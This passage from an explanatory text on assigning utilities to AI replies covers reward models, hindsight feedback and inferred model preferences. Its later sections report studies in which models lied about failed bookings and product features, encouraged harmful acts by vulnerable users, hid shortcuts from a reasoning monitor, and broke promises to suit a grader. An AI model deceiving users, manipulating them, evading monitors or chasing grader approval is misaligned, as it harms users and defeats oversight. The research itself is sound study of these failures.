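| Chance of a safe meal at which the user is indifferent | Utility of being poisoned | "Yes" beats "I" if the mushroom is edible with probability above |
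|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | −19 | 0.9947 |
| 0.99 | −99 | 0.9990 |
| 0.999 | −999 | 0.9999 |

The answers 0.99 and 0.999 look similar, but the second implies that poisoning is ten times as bad. Few people could say with confidence which answer is theirs, so the method is least precise for disasters. The method also requires a separate question for each outcome, and a chat model can write countless replies whose outcomes nobody has listed.

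### Scores from pairwise choices

Developers usually ask people an easier question: which of two replies to the same prompt is better? They use the answers to train a reward model, a network that gives any reply a score. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices. If replies A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.5 of being picked by a rater. When the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a probability of 0.73, and when they differ by 2, it has a probability of 0.88. Training minimises log loss on raters' choices instead of corpus tokens, so a reward model predicts what raters will pick.

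If 73% of raters prefer A to B, A's score is always 1 higher, but very different utilities can produce that preference. A might be slightly better for everyone, with raters often missing the difference. It might be much better, with only some raters able to see why. Or it might be better by 0.1 for 73% of people and worse by 1 for the other 27%, in which case its average utility is about 0.2 lower than B's (0.73 × 0.1 − 0.27 × 1 = −0.197) even though its score is higher.

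Near-unanimous choices can also mislead, because the scores measure how reliably people choose one reply over the other, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If two replies differ only in a spelling mistake, 98% of raters might prefer the clean one, which gives a score difference of 3.9. If one reply calls a death cap mushroom edible and only 60% of raters know enough to reject it, the difference is 0.4.

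The scores also have no common zero across prompts. The formula uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to every reply to one prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged. This matters if a developer wants the model to stay silent whenever its best reply scores below a fixed number, but not if a program only picks among replies to a single question. The developer could include "I don't know" among the replies to every prompt and set its score to 0, but going without an answer is worse for the user on some questions than on others.

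Bradley–Terry scores, unlike true utilities, can't safely be averaged over uncertain outcomes. Suppose raters compare the mushroom outcomes directly, and 73% prefer a safe meal to no meal while 99.9% prefer no meal to being poisoned. With no meal at 0, a safe meal scores 1 and being poisoned scores −6.9. If the mushroom is edible with probability 0.99, "Yes" has an average score of 0.92 and "I" has 0.89, so "Yes" wins. With a utility of −100 for poisoning, the expected utility of "Yes" is −0.01. The score of −6.9 reflects how many raters think poisoning is worse than going hungry, not how much worse they think it is.

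*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless averages such scores with some success. It advises farmers on crops and investors on shares. A language model lists uncertain factors such as climate and prices, estimates how likely each possibility is, and ranks combinations of an action and a situation by how well they serve the user's goal. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the rankings into utilities, and the program picks the action with the highest average utility. It made better decisions than other ways of prompting the same models, with accuracy up to 40% higher. The goals were revenue and investment returns, where errors in the spacing between utilities probably matter less than they would with a small risk of death.

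### Judging before and after the consequences

A rater who scores a reply straight after reading it has to guess its consequences, and the reply can influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on such ratings rewards replies that make people too optimistic. It proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater before asking for a rating.

They tested this with a shopping assistant. Each customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The assistant can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, a larger language model played the customers,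 simulated the consequences and compared pairs of conversations.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two of the products had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half for each version of the assistant. The participants decided whether to buy, then rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Finally, everyone rated the assistant again.

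| Feedback used in training | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful assistant.

Simulated consequences can remove the incentive to mislead even if they are inaccurate. If the simulator isn't given what the assistant told the customer, its errors can't depend on the assistant's claims, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. But inaccurate simulations can still train the assistant to misjudge which products people will like.

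Some mistakes are also harder to detect in hindsight than others. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they wouldn't have known to blame an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a purchase. Likewise, a user who hears "No" and throws away a mushroom never finds out that it was edible. We use expected utility to compare an option with its alternatives, but people see only what followed from the option they took. A simulator could also show what would have followed from the alternatives, and could repeat each case many times so that bad luck doesn't lower the score of good advice.

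### Crediting a reply for the rest of the conversation

A reply can also be useful because of what it leads the user to say next. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply *m* for the whole conversation it leads to. If *h* is the conversation so far and *f* is a possible continuation after the reply, the reward is

Σ P(*f* | *h*, *m*) × R(*h*, *m*, *f*), summed over all continuations *f*

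R scores the complete conversation by adding success at the user's task to a judge model's rating of its interactivity, then subtracting a penalty for length. To estimate R, a language model with a hidden goal plays the user for a limited number of turns. This kind of reward would credit a question such as where the mushroom grew, which helps only after the user answers.

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt that encouraged questions. These are the results with simulated users:

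| Model | Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | Code that passed its tests | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Trained on conversation-level rewards | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The gains over the prompted model average 18.5% in relative terms, but each is only a few points. Ratings of interactivity rose by 46.3%, but the training reward included such a rating, so this is weaker evidence that users benefit. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. The time saved is more convincing, since the shopping study showed that people can be satisfied at the end of a conversation despite a bad outcome.

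### When approval is the target

If a model's reward is the user's approval, influencing the user can be an easier way to get it than helping. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on the conversations with the most positive and most negative ratings, then repeated the cycle.

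In one setting, the user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure tended to bring negative feedback, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence. Within a few rounds of training, the model gave them that encouragement.

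This kind of harm can be hard to spot in averages. In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background text described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else suitable advice.

Adding safety examples throughout training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using a judge model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes left the model with subtler forms of manipulation.

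The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the study can't show how common such users are. It does show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such users, even if they are rare. Evidence from ordinary human feedback is less settled. A 2024 paper concluded that training on this feedback teaches models to mislead the people who evaluate their programs and their answers to reading questions. A post on the ICLR Blogposts site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, criticises that paper's set-up and reports that the result failed to replicate in the one setting tested.

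### Whose utility counts

A reply can affect people other than the user. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the shop has none. If the assistant is honest, it makes no sale, and the shop and the customer each get a utility of 0. If it lies, the shop gets 0.3 and the customer gets −1. With equal weights, the lie has a total utility of −0.7. Lying is the better choice only if the shop's interests count more than about 3.3 times as much as the customer's. A developer who trains the assistant on sales alone in effect gives the customer's interests no weight.

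Effects on third parties can change which word is best, even when the user and the developer agree. If the mushroom is edible with probability 0.9995, "Yes" is slightly better than "I" for a user who will eat it alone, because the expected loss from poisoning, 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05, is smaller than the expert's fee of 0.1. If the user is cooking for six guests, a poisonous mushroom would poison all seven people. When all seven count equally, "Yes" still saves the fee of 0.1, but the expected loss rises to 0.0005 × 700 = 0.35, so "I" is better. The guests never see the conversation, so the model can't learn this from their ratings or thanks.

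In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all maximise expected utility and the group is indifferent whenever every member is. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The standard gamble can't determine them either, because multiplying one person's utilities by 10 changes none of that person's choices but gives them ten times the influence on the sum. Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 isn't neutral, because if one person's worst case is a wasted afternoon and another's is being poisoned, the two would count equally.

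A designer may prefer to set limits instead of weights, for example by forbidding lies to customers however much the shop would gain from them. Another option is to let a representative group decide. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Utility Engineering*) changed a model's preferences to match those of a citizen assembly and report that this reduced political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. Someone still has to decide who sits in such an assembly and how to combine its members' views.

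### Testing an assignment of utilities

The most direct test of a set of utilities is whether replies with higher scores lead to better outcomes on average. In the shopping study, customers' first ratings correlated significantly with their true utility when the assistant had learned from hindsight (*p* = 0.0005), but not when it had learned from immediate feedback (*p* = 0.47). Both groups answered the same rating question, so whether a rating tracks utility depends partly on the model that writes the replies. Developers therefore need to repeat the test after training. Testing for rare disasters takes far more cases, for the same reason that estimating them takes so many rollouts.

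Utilities should also stay the same when the question is reworded. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble that would save 200 on average. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain one. An interviewer who used only one description would get a precise utility, but would get a different one with the other description. Asking both ways at least shows how wide the range is.

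The range may not matter, however. When the mushroom is edible with probability 0.9, "I" beats "Yes" for any utility of poisoning below −1, so interviews that suggest −19 and −999 lead to the same advice. When the probability is 0.998, the two words tie at −50, so −19 favors "Yes" and −999 favors "I". A designer can calculate where the best word changes and measure carefully only the utilities near such a point. The designer can also check whether the numbers affect the model's words at all, since many models barely react to a stated penalty for errors.

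A score can pass these tests before training and still become unreliable when a model is trained hard to raise it, because training produces replies that the tests never covered. A developer can strengthen this optimization in stages and compare the score with a separate measure of the outcome at each stage. In the shopping study, the warning sign was that satisfaction rose while true utility fell.

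### Two cases from 2026

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the first case, a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew in the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't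 see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

A shortage of such terms was some evidence of honest work before the penalty, but weaker evidence afterward, because the penalty discouraged their use. A designer who assigns a negative utility to admissions may reduce the admissions without reducing the acts themselves. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when a monitor misses some violations, the reward for completing a task can exceed the expected penalty, and more training can then make a model better at evading the monitor.

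The second case is about what a model learns from being graded. Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that had no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents reported that the automated grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The model then had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

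| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the grader seemed to want honesty, the late version was more honest than the early one, so a test that gave this impression would have made it look better. The reward was supposed to convey the developers' utilities, but the model's behaviour came to depend heavily on what the grader seemed to want. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect, increasing its average shift towards the grader's supposed preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

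The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji reports that the same method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models were trained differently, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it harder to predict which models will side with their grader.

### Inferring the utilities a model already acts on

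Researchers can also work backwards from a model's choices to the utilities that would explain them. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with the polite-speech formula, which weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to have the right mix of both. They told models how a speaker rated something like a friend's cake, from one to five stars, and offered eight remarks to choose from. They then found the weights that best explained the choices.

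Among models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the versions that reasoned before answering put more weight on information than on kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in the expected direction, but more than the same goals shift people's weights. Murthy and colleagues also tracked eight combinations of open model, feedback data and training method during training. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method. If that holds more widely, a designer can't count on new feedback to override what a model has already learned.

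The weights summarise the models' behaviour roughly. On choices not used in the fitting, the average squared error was 0.03 with the inferred weights and 0.06 with randomly drawn ones. The formula assumes that only these three aims matter, so it would assign weights to them even for a model with some other aim.

Mazeika and colleagues assume less about what models value. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and fitted these to the choices with the formula

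P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. The fitted utilities included some that no developer would be likely to choose, such as a higher value on AI systems than on people. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the spacing comes from how consistently a model chooses, so it takes questions about gambles to show whether the numbers work as utilities under uncertainty.

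Whether these preferences are stable is disputed. After a year of trying to extract utility functions from language models, the blogger lydianottingham now doubts that such functions are a helpful description of the models. The post, *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, uses Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong preferences, which persist across reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which appear in averages over many trials but flip under different conditions. It proposes describing a model by the probabilities of what it does next in each state.

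The post's further objection, that models' outputs are partly random, is weaker because the formula above already allows for random choices. Dependence on context is a more serious problem. If a model picks the parrot over some other gift 90% of the time with one wording and 10% of the time with another, the average is 50%, which the fit counts as indifference. A model that always answers "A" would also look indifferent, because the researchers present each pair in both orders. Larger models' averages were more decisive, so the order of the options can't explain most of their choices. But testing both orders covers only a small part of the variation in real conversations.

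Zhou and Ackerman's writing competitions suggest that preferences can also be stable across one kind of question without carrying over to another task. To predict a model's advice about mushrooms, a researcher would have to fit its utilities to its replies in conversations about mushrooms, then test them on new conversations with different wording and stakes.
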